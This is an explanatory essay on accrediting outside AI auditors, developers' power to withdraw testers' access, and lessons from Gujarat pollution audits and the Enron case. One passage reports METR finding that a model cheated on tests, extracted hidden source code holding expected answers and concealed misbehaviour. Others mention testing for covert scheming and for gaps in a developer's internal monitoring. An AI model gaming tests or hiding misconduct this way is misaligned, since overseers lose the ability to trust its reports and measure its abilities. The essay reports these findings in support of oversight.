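# Accrediting third-party AI auditors and protecting testers who report adverse findings

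## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what they depend on

In a third-party AI assessment, people outside the company that builds an AI system examine the system or the company. Developers of the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish summaries, called system cards or model cards. Outsiders check whether those summaries are accurate and look for dangers the developer missed. The usual reasons for using outsiders, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), are that they have fewer conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of methods and expertise. The paper adds that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

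If developers published everything for the public to judge, some of the detail would help attackers or competitors, and much of it would mean little to non-specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as accountants do with company books. Several of the paper's writers work for organisations that do such assessments or hope to, so they have a stake in the proposal. According to the paper, auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The existing field of outside assessment was small, with probably a few hundred full-time staff worldwide.

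### Four kinds of outside tester

In the most familiar arrangement, the developer picks an auditing firm, pays it and agrees in a contract what it will examine. Some leading developers already buy conventional security audits this way. Brundage and colleagues guess that an audit of a frontier AI system would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for a light engagement of a few weeks to a few months, and $1 million or more for one that relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's word. They describe both figures as very uncertain.

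Under a strict definition, this auditor may not be a third party. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, and call the hired auditor "second-party". They concede that the distinction blurs in practice. Brundage and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include any outside body.

Developers also invite specialist evaluators to test models before release. METR, a nonprofit, measures what models can do on their own; Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers; SecureBio studies biological risks. Such organisations depend on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Their contracts are usually confidential, and the developer often has a say in what is published and when. For instance, OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems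 before findings are published, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

In autumn 2026 some of these evaluators moved inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed a month later, covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms at OpenAI are narrower than "embedded" might suggest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working there for four months under rules that limit their access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review one set of internal tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of employee-level access in September.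 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot does not meet that pledge.

Government institutes do similar work with public money. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. They have had some of the deepest access of any outside testers. The public hears little about this work, though the British institute publishes more than most.

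Anyone can open an account and start testing. Independent researchers, including academics, journalists and hobbyists, have no contract with the developer beyond its terms of service, and nobody at the company chooses their questions or edits their findings. But security research sometimes means breaking those terms, and the developer can close the researcher's account. There is a separate debate about whether researchers should have a safe harbour, meaning protection for good-faith testing.

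| Kind of tester | Who pays | Usual access | Who can end the access | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor the developer hires | The developer | Whatever the contract lists: systems, records, sometimes staff | The developer, as far as the contract allows | The developer; others as the contract allows |
| Evaluator invited before release | Philanthropy, developers, or both | A pre-release interface, usually for a short time; on-site work in a few pilots | The developer, as far as the contract allows | The developer first; the public through a system card or the evaluator's own report |
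| Government institute | Taxpayers | A pre-release interface, sometimes with internal documents or safeguards removed | The developer, unless a law compels access | The developer and the government; the public in part |
| Independent researcher | A university, employer or grant, or nobody | The same as any customer | The developer, by suspending the account | Anyone the researcher chooses to tell |

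In every row, the developer has some power to deny access. How much that matters depends on what else the developer controls. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) judges independence by who decides which systems are examined, what questions the tester may ask and how much of the findings is made public. By that measure, the researcher with an ordinary account is the most independent of the four kinds of tester, but also sees the least.

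### What each level of access can reveal

A tester's institutional title does not reliably indicate how much access that tester has. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI accidents, defines access by what an investigator can reach, because the same party may have different access in different cases. Its standard example of an investigator with the shallowest access is a government regulator who arrives after the accident.

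Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

A tester using the public interface can type questions and read answers. If a cleverly worded request gets a dangerous answer, the tester has shown that the safeguards on the real product fail. If the model refuses, the tester learns much less, because a refusal looks the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer.

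Developers can give outside testers a special interface to a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. This gives testers an idea of the worst case, in which someone has defeated every safeguard.

Access to the model's internals may let a tester see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, the numerical activity inside the network, or the weights (the stored numbers that make up the model). The tester may also be able to retrain the model. A model can do badly on biology questions and still contain knowledge that a little retraining on chosen data may reveal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, review research in which methods of this kind found dangerous capabilities that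 questioning alone had missed. They also note that word probabilities can let a tester work out parts of the model's design, and that deeper access raises the risk of theft. They think on-site work, controlled interfaces and similar precautions can probably manage those risks.

Evaluators can learn things from company documents and staff that no test of the model will show, such as whether the developer removed dangerous biology papers from the training data, whether the model on sale is the one they tested, and whether managers followed their own rule for approving a release. METR has read an unredacted version of one developer's safety document, which let it tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader case for working inside companies, arguing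 that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, before release, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo is an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to see how a test of the finished product could reveal a gap in a company's internal monitoring.

The technical names for these levels are black-box access (inputs and outputs only), grey-box access (a partial view of the internals) and white-box access (the full view). Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" for documents, training data and similar material. Usage varies, so readers need more detail than a label such as "grey-box access". For example, Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model as black-box because the tester still sees only questions and answers, while Brundage and colleagues put it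 outside the box.

Outside evaluators also need enough time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run the ones that failed. As of January 2026, most outside testers had only black-box access.

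### What developers use outsiders for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, distinguishes three uses of outside assessment. They are easy to confuse in a system card, where all three may appear as "external testing".

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may re-run its tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, or check the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. For the biological weapons claim, a reviewer might ask whether a quiz on laboratory protocols covers the step that stops amateurs or only tests general microbiology. Reviewers need detailed documentation, including the exact questions and scoring rules, and to re-run the tests they also need a nearly identical model. A reviewer who stays within the developer's framework may also overlook the same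 problems the developer did.

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "robustness" for assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods, such as running tests they designed or attacking the safeguards as a criminal would. These testers need more time with the model but can often work with fewer documents. A safety claim is stronger when two independent methods support it, though much depends on the individual tester's skill.

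Supplementation means supplying expertise the developer lacks. For example, a company with no virologists might bring some in to design its internal tests. The Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding specialised knowledge or capacity. The work is useful, but it does not serve as a check on the developer.

The Forum also wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, whereas Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to satisfy a sceptical outsider. Both accept that some secrets need protecting, but they disagree about who should bear the consequences when secrecy leaves a question unanswered, and the Forum's position is more favourable to its members.

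Buck, writing on the forum LessWrong, makes a different distinction, between finding new facts about a model and analysing the evidence a developer already has. The skills seem so different to him that he doubts one organisation should do both. If he is right, customers would learn very little from a single "AI auditor" accreditation, because someone who is good at breaking safeguards may be poor at judging a written safety argument.

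### Four kinds of official status

Imagine a firm called Larch, with twelve staff, that tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

To register, Larch sends a public office the names of its owners and a list of its clients, and the office adds the firm to a public list. Anyone can then look up who owns Larch, but the entry doesn't prove that its biologists know their subject.

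Accreditation requires more of the firm. An authoritative body examines Larch's methods, staff and sources of income, and formally recognises it as competent and independent enough to do a specified kind of audit. The recognition covers only that kind, so Larch might deserve accreditation for biological testing and still be unqualified to judge how well a developer protects its model weights from theft. In the UK the national accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

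Certification is a statement that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. If Larch checks a model against a published biosecurity standard and declares that it passes, Larch has certified the model. Larch itself receives accreditation and issues certificates. Groves and colleagues use "certification" more narrowly, for the competence of individual professionals. By their definition, Larch's chief biologist might be certified while the firm is accredited.

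A licence is legal permission to sell audits. Under a licensing law, Larch would commit an offence by selling audits without one, however good its work. Where accreditation is voluntary, developers can still hire unaccredited auditors. California law and a federal bill use another term, "independent verification organisation", for an auditor with a special public status.

The developer opens its systems to the auditor, Larch, which reports what it finds. The accreditor checks Larch and can withdraw its recognition. The public authority approves the accreditor's standards and steps in when audits are negligent or misleading. Brundage and colleagues favour roughly this arrangement, with private auditors under public oversight. They argue that most governments would struggle to hire enough experts and keep pace with the technology, and that a purely private system would lack minimum standards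 and real penalties for bad work. In January 2026 they were still recommending that someone set up an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors.

### Two ways for an audit to fail

Larch may be unfit for the job. Its tests might measure only textbook knowledge, or it might depend so heavily on one developer's fees that its staff no longer look hard for problems. A clean report from Larch would then be worse than no report, because customers and officials would rely on it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly constructed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

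Or Larch may be competent, discover that the developer's claim is false, and soften the finding or leave it out. To outsiders, a report that omits a bad finding can look just like one from an auditor who found nothing. Larch needs to stay on good terms with the developer to get access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues see this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could put that access at risk. Some organisations are more exposed to this pressure than others. Buck writes that his organisation, Redwood, depends little on official relationships with developers and would survive losing them. A firm like Larch, whose whole business is testing models before release, might not.

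Accreditation helps with unfit auditors, since an accreditor can inspect Larch's methods and accounts. It does little for an auditor that fears the developer won't invite it back, because the accreditor has no say in that decision. Guaranteed access would protect an honest auditor from retaliation, but it would also keep an incompetent one in place.

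## How access that can be withdrawn discourages honest reports

An adverse finding is a result that contradicts a developer's claims, shows a breach of its commitments or reveals a serious risk. If Larch, the imaginary firm that tests models for biological risks, expects to lose the next contract over such a finding, it has a reason to be lenient with the model, even if nobody has threatened the firm. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people hold back from honest testing or reporting because they fear the consequences.

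If the contract allows termination at will, the developer can cut off access at any time without giving a reason. The developer can also let the contract run out and hire someone else to test the next model, which requires no clause. Apollo Research (2026) calls the present system a "voluntary access paradigm". Even basic evidence depends on the developer's goodwill. Reading a model's written reasoning is a primary way to tell whether it has noticed that it is in a test, and evaluators can do this only if the developer lets them.

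### From the first test to the published report

Larch first has to choose what to test. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. If Larch wants to be invited back, it may accept a narrow scope without argument, or drop a test it expects the model to fail badly. Once testing starts, a developer that can terminate access at will could see alarming early results and close Larch's account before the firm has confirmed them. To avoid this, Larch might put off its most provocative tests until the end and never reach them.

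The developer may also be able to watch Larch at work, since the questions usually run through the developer's own computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust the independence or results of an evaluation when the evaluators lack privacy. One partial fix is "zero-data retention where needed," which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions among the arrangements the company has made for outside testers.

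How thoroughly Larch tests depends partly on how much time it has. A short testing window gives a nervous auditor an acceptable reason to stop early, though it doesn't frighten anyone into silence. Outsiders cannot tell whether Larch stopped because it ran out of time or because it was afraid to continue.

The developer reviews Larch's draft report, which can catch factual errors and trade secrets. The review also lets the developer negotiate the wording, so "the safeguards failed" may become "the safeguards have room for improvement". Larch may even soften the sentence before the developer sees it, to avoid the argument, and comparing the draft with the final report would not reveal that change.

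The need for access can also shape a report openly. Buck says METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies. He argues that easy comparisons give developers more to lose by sharing private information. That may be a sensible trade, but it leaves out comparisons that a customer or an official might badly want.

Confidentiality terms and approval rights mainly affect publication. If they cover the finding itself, the developer can stop Larch from telling anyone about it. They can also discourage work much earlier, because an auditor who knows that only the developer may ever read an adverse finding has less reason to spend weeks establishing one, although the developer might still fix the problem.

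### A simple model of the auditor's choice

Suppose Larch finds that a model gives real help with making a biological weapon, although the developer claims it does not. Larch can report the finding or issue a clean report.

Let V be the value to Larch of future access to this developer's models. Let r0 be the chance of renewed access after a clean report, and r1 the chance after an adverse one. Let p be the chance that someone discovers the concealment, and C what the discovery would cost Larch in penalties and lost business.

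If Larch reports honestly, it can expect r1 × V. If it conceals the finding, it can expect r0 × V, minus p × C. So Larch gains by reporting honestly when

p × C > (r0 − r1) × V.

The left-hand side is the expected cost to Larch of concealing the finding, and the right-hand side is the cost of reporting it honestly. Suppose future access is worth $5 million, and the chance of renewal is 0.9 after a clean report and 0.5 after an adverse one. Honesty then costs Larch 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million. If the chance of discovery is 0.1, C must exceed $20 million for honesty to cost Larch less than concealment.

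Larch has twelve staff and probably does not have $20 million to lose. If the whole firm is worth $5 million, bankruptcy limits its loss to about that amount, and a larger fine would not add any deterrence. The chance of discovery would then have to rise above 0.4. Any scheme that relies mainly on heavy penalties for small auditors has this problem.

Most proposed remedies change one of these terms. The table starts from the same figures and changes one thing at a time.

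| Remedy | What it changes | Illustrative change | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that protect access after an adverse finding | Raises r1 | From 0.5 to 0.8 | $5 million |
| More clients, or money from elsewhere | Lowers V | From $5 million to $1 million | $4 million |
| Repeat checks of auditors' work, or safe ways for staff to report concealment | Raises p | From 0.1 to 0.4 | $5 million |
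| Fines, liability or loss of accreditation | Raises C | Depends on the penalty | $20 million, as before |
| Someone other than the developer chooses the auditor | Makes r0 and r1 equal | Both 0.7 | Zero |

One remedy can change several terms. Accreditation raises C because an accredited auditor has a status to lose. But if a law made developers hire accredited auditors, each client would probably be worth more to Larch, so V would rise too. Another remedy is to pay auditors from a common fund. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier AI companies to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, starting with contributions from founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. The proposal calls philanthropic support for assessments unpredictable and insufficient. A fund like this could free Larch from depending on one company's fees, but the company would still control access to its models.

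An evaluator can also try to discourage a developer from withholding access by giving bad marks for whatever it could not check. Buck argues that if evaluators just make their best guess, a company that is doing surprisingly poorly is better off hiding the fact, but if they assume the worst, the company can dismiss them as ignorant. His example is AI Lab Watch, a site that rates developers. It marked Google down on security because the company disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

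The model leaves out professional conscience, and many people would report a dangerous AI model whatever the consequences for them. It also leaves out that some evaluators live on donations, and a reputation for blunt reports may help them raise money. The model treats r1 as a known number, but Larch can only guess how the developer will react. If Larch guesses too low, it may keep quiet even though the developer would have taken the news well. Other developers may be watching too, in which case a report could affect more than one contract.

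Concealment is also rarely as clear-cut as it is in the model. Larch can report the finding but bury it on page 40. It can also skip the test that would have produced the finding, with almost no chance of being caught. Where the developer can veto publication, Larch may not be able to publish an honest report at all. Experiments on who pays the auditor are a better guide than this arithmetic to how strongly money sways people.

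### What evaluators have disclosed about their terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but OpenAI must first approve it in writing. Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs and any work an assessor creates by using them. It also includes the terms of the agreement, so an assessor normally could not reveal them without permission. The excerpts do not cover termination.

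One excerpt exempts results obtained on the version of a model that OpenAI has made generally available. The exemption does not cover versions that OpenAI never released, such as a helpful-only version, in which an evaluator like Larch would be most likely to find dangerous knowledge. Under the same excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years, except for trade secrets, and assessors may make disclosures that a law or court requires.

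METR has written more openly than most about how such terms work. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explained that METR did its early work with developers under nondisclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and that no other METR report on its website had required such approval. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, a catalogue entry for the report, describes this openness as unusual. Sato, who works at METR, later listed some of what the published version left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions or tone.

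The same approval requirement applied in June 2026 to METR's report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not interfere with the conclusions. METR (2026) says that it changed no conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR also said that it is very reasonable for developers to check such reports for accidental leaks.

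On METR's standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating on tests than any other public model METR had evaluated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The cheating was so common that METR could not produce a reliable measure of the model's abilities. METR also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents.

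According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could veto publication of the review, which was a pilot. METR wants to remove this power from future reviews. The section under review, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could also redact sensitive information, and METR could have indicated where it did so. Anthropic made no redactions. METR was free throughout to say publicly that a review was under way, so if Anthropic had used its veto, people could have asked where the review was.

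METR found that Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold for concern, but one of the 16 never directly answered the question. The lowest risk staff could choose was "<50% chance", which covers anything from zero to nearly 50%. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. Anthropic saw a draft list of METR's disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. METR then produced a second version of the review that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It published both versions, with its criticism intact in the original, and recommended that readers use the original.

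Information about testing time is easier to find, though still patchy. Most of the figures in the table below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of an AI model and some spot checks. The list includes only evaluations with disclosed durations, so it may not be typical.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
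|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
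| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, which appears to be the longest documented window among recent models. None of the other windows in the table reaches the European Union's benchmark of 20 business days. The UK institute doesn't need developers' fees, but it still had no more than three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Miclchen's compilation covers the institute's testing time but not its confidentiality or review terms.

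Apollo Research first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and had less than twelve days to test it. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card. A less scrupulous evaluator could have run its usual tests and reported finding no problems.

Apollo Research and METR have opposite policies on payment. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) says Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. METR relies on donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant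 amount of free model access from them.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on results. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a developer whose outside testers included METR and Apollo said much the same about the private consultants it had sometimes paid. These promises protect the fee for the current job, but they do not stop a developer from hiring someone else next time, which is the part of the problem r1 describes.

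Evaluators with other sources of support have less to fear from losing access. METR's *Updates* reports donation commitments of around $71 million over six months in 2026. Redwood is in a similar position, though Buck says that being shut out by developers would be "a bummer". For such groups, V is mostly the value of research they could not do without access, and losing it would hurt them but not close them down.

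### How much evidence of silence there is

There is little direct evidence that contracted evaluators hold back. None of the disclosures above includes a case in which an evaluator softened or withheld a finding to keep its access. Brundage and colleagues don't document such a case either, but they say that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld negative findings, which is a reason to worry.

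Anthropic and OpenAI both recently kept working with METR even after it reported adverse findings. After its critical review of May 2026, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. After it published the cheating results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR publicly reported that they had found new vulnerabilities.

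That is encouraging, but METR is an unusual evaluator. It is well known and doesn't need the developers' money, and a company that dropped it after a critical report would attract attention. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion and did not think GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. These cases don't show what would happen to Larch if it reported, a week before launch, that a model was too dangerous to release.

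Even if testers often withheld adverse findings, the public would have trouble detecting it, because nobody publishes a list of the reports that never came out. An independent researcher can at least announce that a company has suspended their account, but a contracted evaluator may have promised to keep even the terms of the contract secret.

METR has good reasons for its confidentiality rules, but rules like these could keep the public from learning that a developer has cut off an evaluator's access. METR (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer has provided an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns staff against confirming that it does not have access to something, because people could then work out by elimination what it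 does have. Under such rules, most of an evaluator's own staff might not know that it had lost access.

The people who could best describe this pressure also have the most to lose by describing it. A commenter on Buck's post compared an assessor to someone whose sibling confides everything on the condition that their parents never find out. The commenter wrote that the assessor loses either access or integrity, whether it tells or keeps quiet. Buck agreed that the tension is "pretty concerning". So the case for worrying about contracted evaluators rests mainly on their incentives and on contract terms that would let a developer use those incentives. The good record of a few prominent evaluators is only weak evidence against widespread silence.

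### Why developers want to be able to end access

Developers have real secrets to protect. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to sign confidentiality agreements, follow strict data-handling rules and show that they can keep information safe before they receive any. Evaluators are obvious targets for thieves, especially if they can use models with the safeguards removed. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

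Developers could guard against most of the dangers they cite without a right to end access for no reason, because a contract could name those dangers as grounds for ending it. If Larch leaks a confidential document, the developer can end access for that reason. The same applies to misuse, such as a staff member using a helpful-only model outside the agreed tests. A tester might also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The developer can limit the number of questions, watch for unusual volumes and treat copying as a breach. The contract can also let the developer end access if a new law or a court order forbids it to share the model.

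A developer may suspect a leak without being able to prove it, and waiting for proof could give a thief time to take the model. The developer therefore needs to be able to suspend access immediately and explain why afterwards, but that is a much smaller power than being able to end access at will.

The best argument for termination without cause is that the developer may need to keep its reason secret. The police may be investigating one of Larch's employees, for example, or the developer may be about to cancel the model and not want its competitors to know. Even then, the developer could give its reason in confidence to someone both sides trust.

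Developers could also respond to stricter terms by sharing less. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* notes that security worries already make many developers hesitant to grant deep access. A company that cannot easily withdraw a helpful-only model may never share it. Larch's access would then be protected, but only to a model from which it could learn very little. This is a serious objection to protections that ignore security, but a right to suspend access quickly for a stated reason would answer much of it.

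A developer may still have ordinary business reasons to stop working with Larch. Supporting an outside team takes engineers' time, and the developer may come to think that Larch's tests are poor. Some developers will be right about that, and it would be odd to make them keep a bad auditor. But a developer who dislikes an adverse finding can also say that the tests were poor, and Larch would have no easy way to prove otherwise. The problem is worst when a contract ends, because a developer who doesn't renew it has nothing to explain. Better termination clauses would protect Larch while it finishes the current job, but they would not get it another contract.

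## What other industries show about auditors chosen and paid by the audited

Companies in other industries have hired their own auditors for decades, and researchers have sometimes been able to check the auditors' reports against the facts. The strongest evidence comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant picks a private audit firm and pays it. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution in the wastewater and the chimneys, and send their report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

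These auditors had official credentials. Each team needed four people with degrees in specified sciences, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

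For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The trial covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. It changed several things at once, so it provides weaker evidence for any single change than for the whole package.

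| Change | How it worked | Evidence for its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor | None |
| Central payment | A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit | None |
| Re-measurement | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about 10 days after the auditor | Tentative: at plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after a recent re-check |
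| Incentive pay, second year only | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000 | Some: reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing |

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still under the old rules, to check how honest ordinary audits were. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

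Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked at plants with and without the new rules during the same period, and they reported more violations at the plants with them. This matters for accreditation because each firm held the same certificate at both. The researchers also compared these firms' readings with the colleges' readings, and the difference pointed the same way but was too imprecise to be conclusive. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. At the plants that had them, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

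Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the experimenters' own research network, gives the drop as 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. For readings more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, but it seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over, so an honest report gave those plants little reason to clean up.

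Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the package depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody re-checks their work, they can pocket the extra money. If someone re-checks the work but plants still choose the auditor, auditors known for leniency still win business. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. So the experiment is good evidence for the combination, but it doesn't prove that random assignment works by itself.

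Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software makes the match, so neither the regulator nor the auditor has any say in it, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL gives no results for the statewide version. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. They also require random assignment, but one clause lists audits that the company itself assigns, and it isn't clear how the two fit together. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and the ministry was still choosing an agency to run the scheme at the end of 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* points out that, under the rules, an official's findings override the auditor's and nobody has to publish the audit report.

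### Enron and the 2002 reforms

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and the auditor of Enron, a Texas energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, a partner on Andersen's internal standards team who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

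State boards licensed Andersen's accountants, and a rival firm, Deloitte, reviewed Andersen's quality controls in 2001 and passed them. The licences were reasonable evidence that Andersen's people knew accounting, and the firm's own expert, Bass, had spotted part of the problem. But neither the licences nor the review showed that Andersen would sideline him when an important client complained.

The threat of severe punishment did not prevent this either. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had practically ceased to exist.

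Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a nonprofit oversight board, which decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine auditors. It also barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and moved the hiring of the auditor from management to a committee of independent directors, though the audited company still pays. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress left that out. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

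The act also left auditors less room to soften bad news. At larger listed companies, the auditor must give an opinion on internal controls, the company's own checks against error and fraud in its accounts. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* says the auditor must give an adverse opinion if it finds a "material weakness", meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant misstatement. It may not write that the controls are effective except for one problem, or that they are "sufficiently effective". If the company restricts what the auditor can examine, the auditor must decline to give an opinion, explain why, and still describe any material weakness it has found.

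Larch, the imaginary AI testing firm, has no such rule to cite when a developer asks for gentler wording. If it had one, it could say that it had no control over the wording.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt most US-listed companies from the requirement for an outside opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). Corporate managers have long complained about the cost.

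### Making a dismissal public

A listed company in the United States can dismiss its auditor, but it must file a public report within four business days, according to the law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. The company must state whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor resigned or declined to continue. The SEC also requires it to disclose any disagreements with the auditor during the last two full financial years and the time since. A disagreement means any unresolved difference over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that might have affected the auditor's report.

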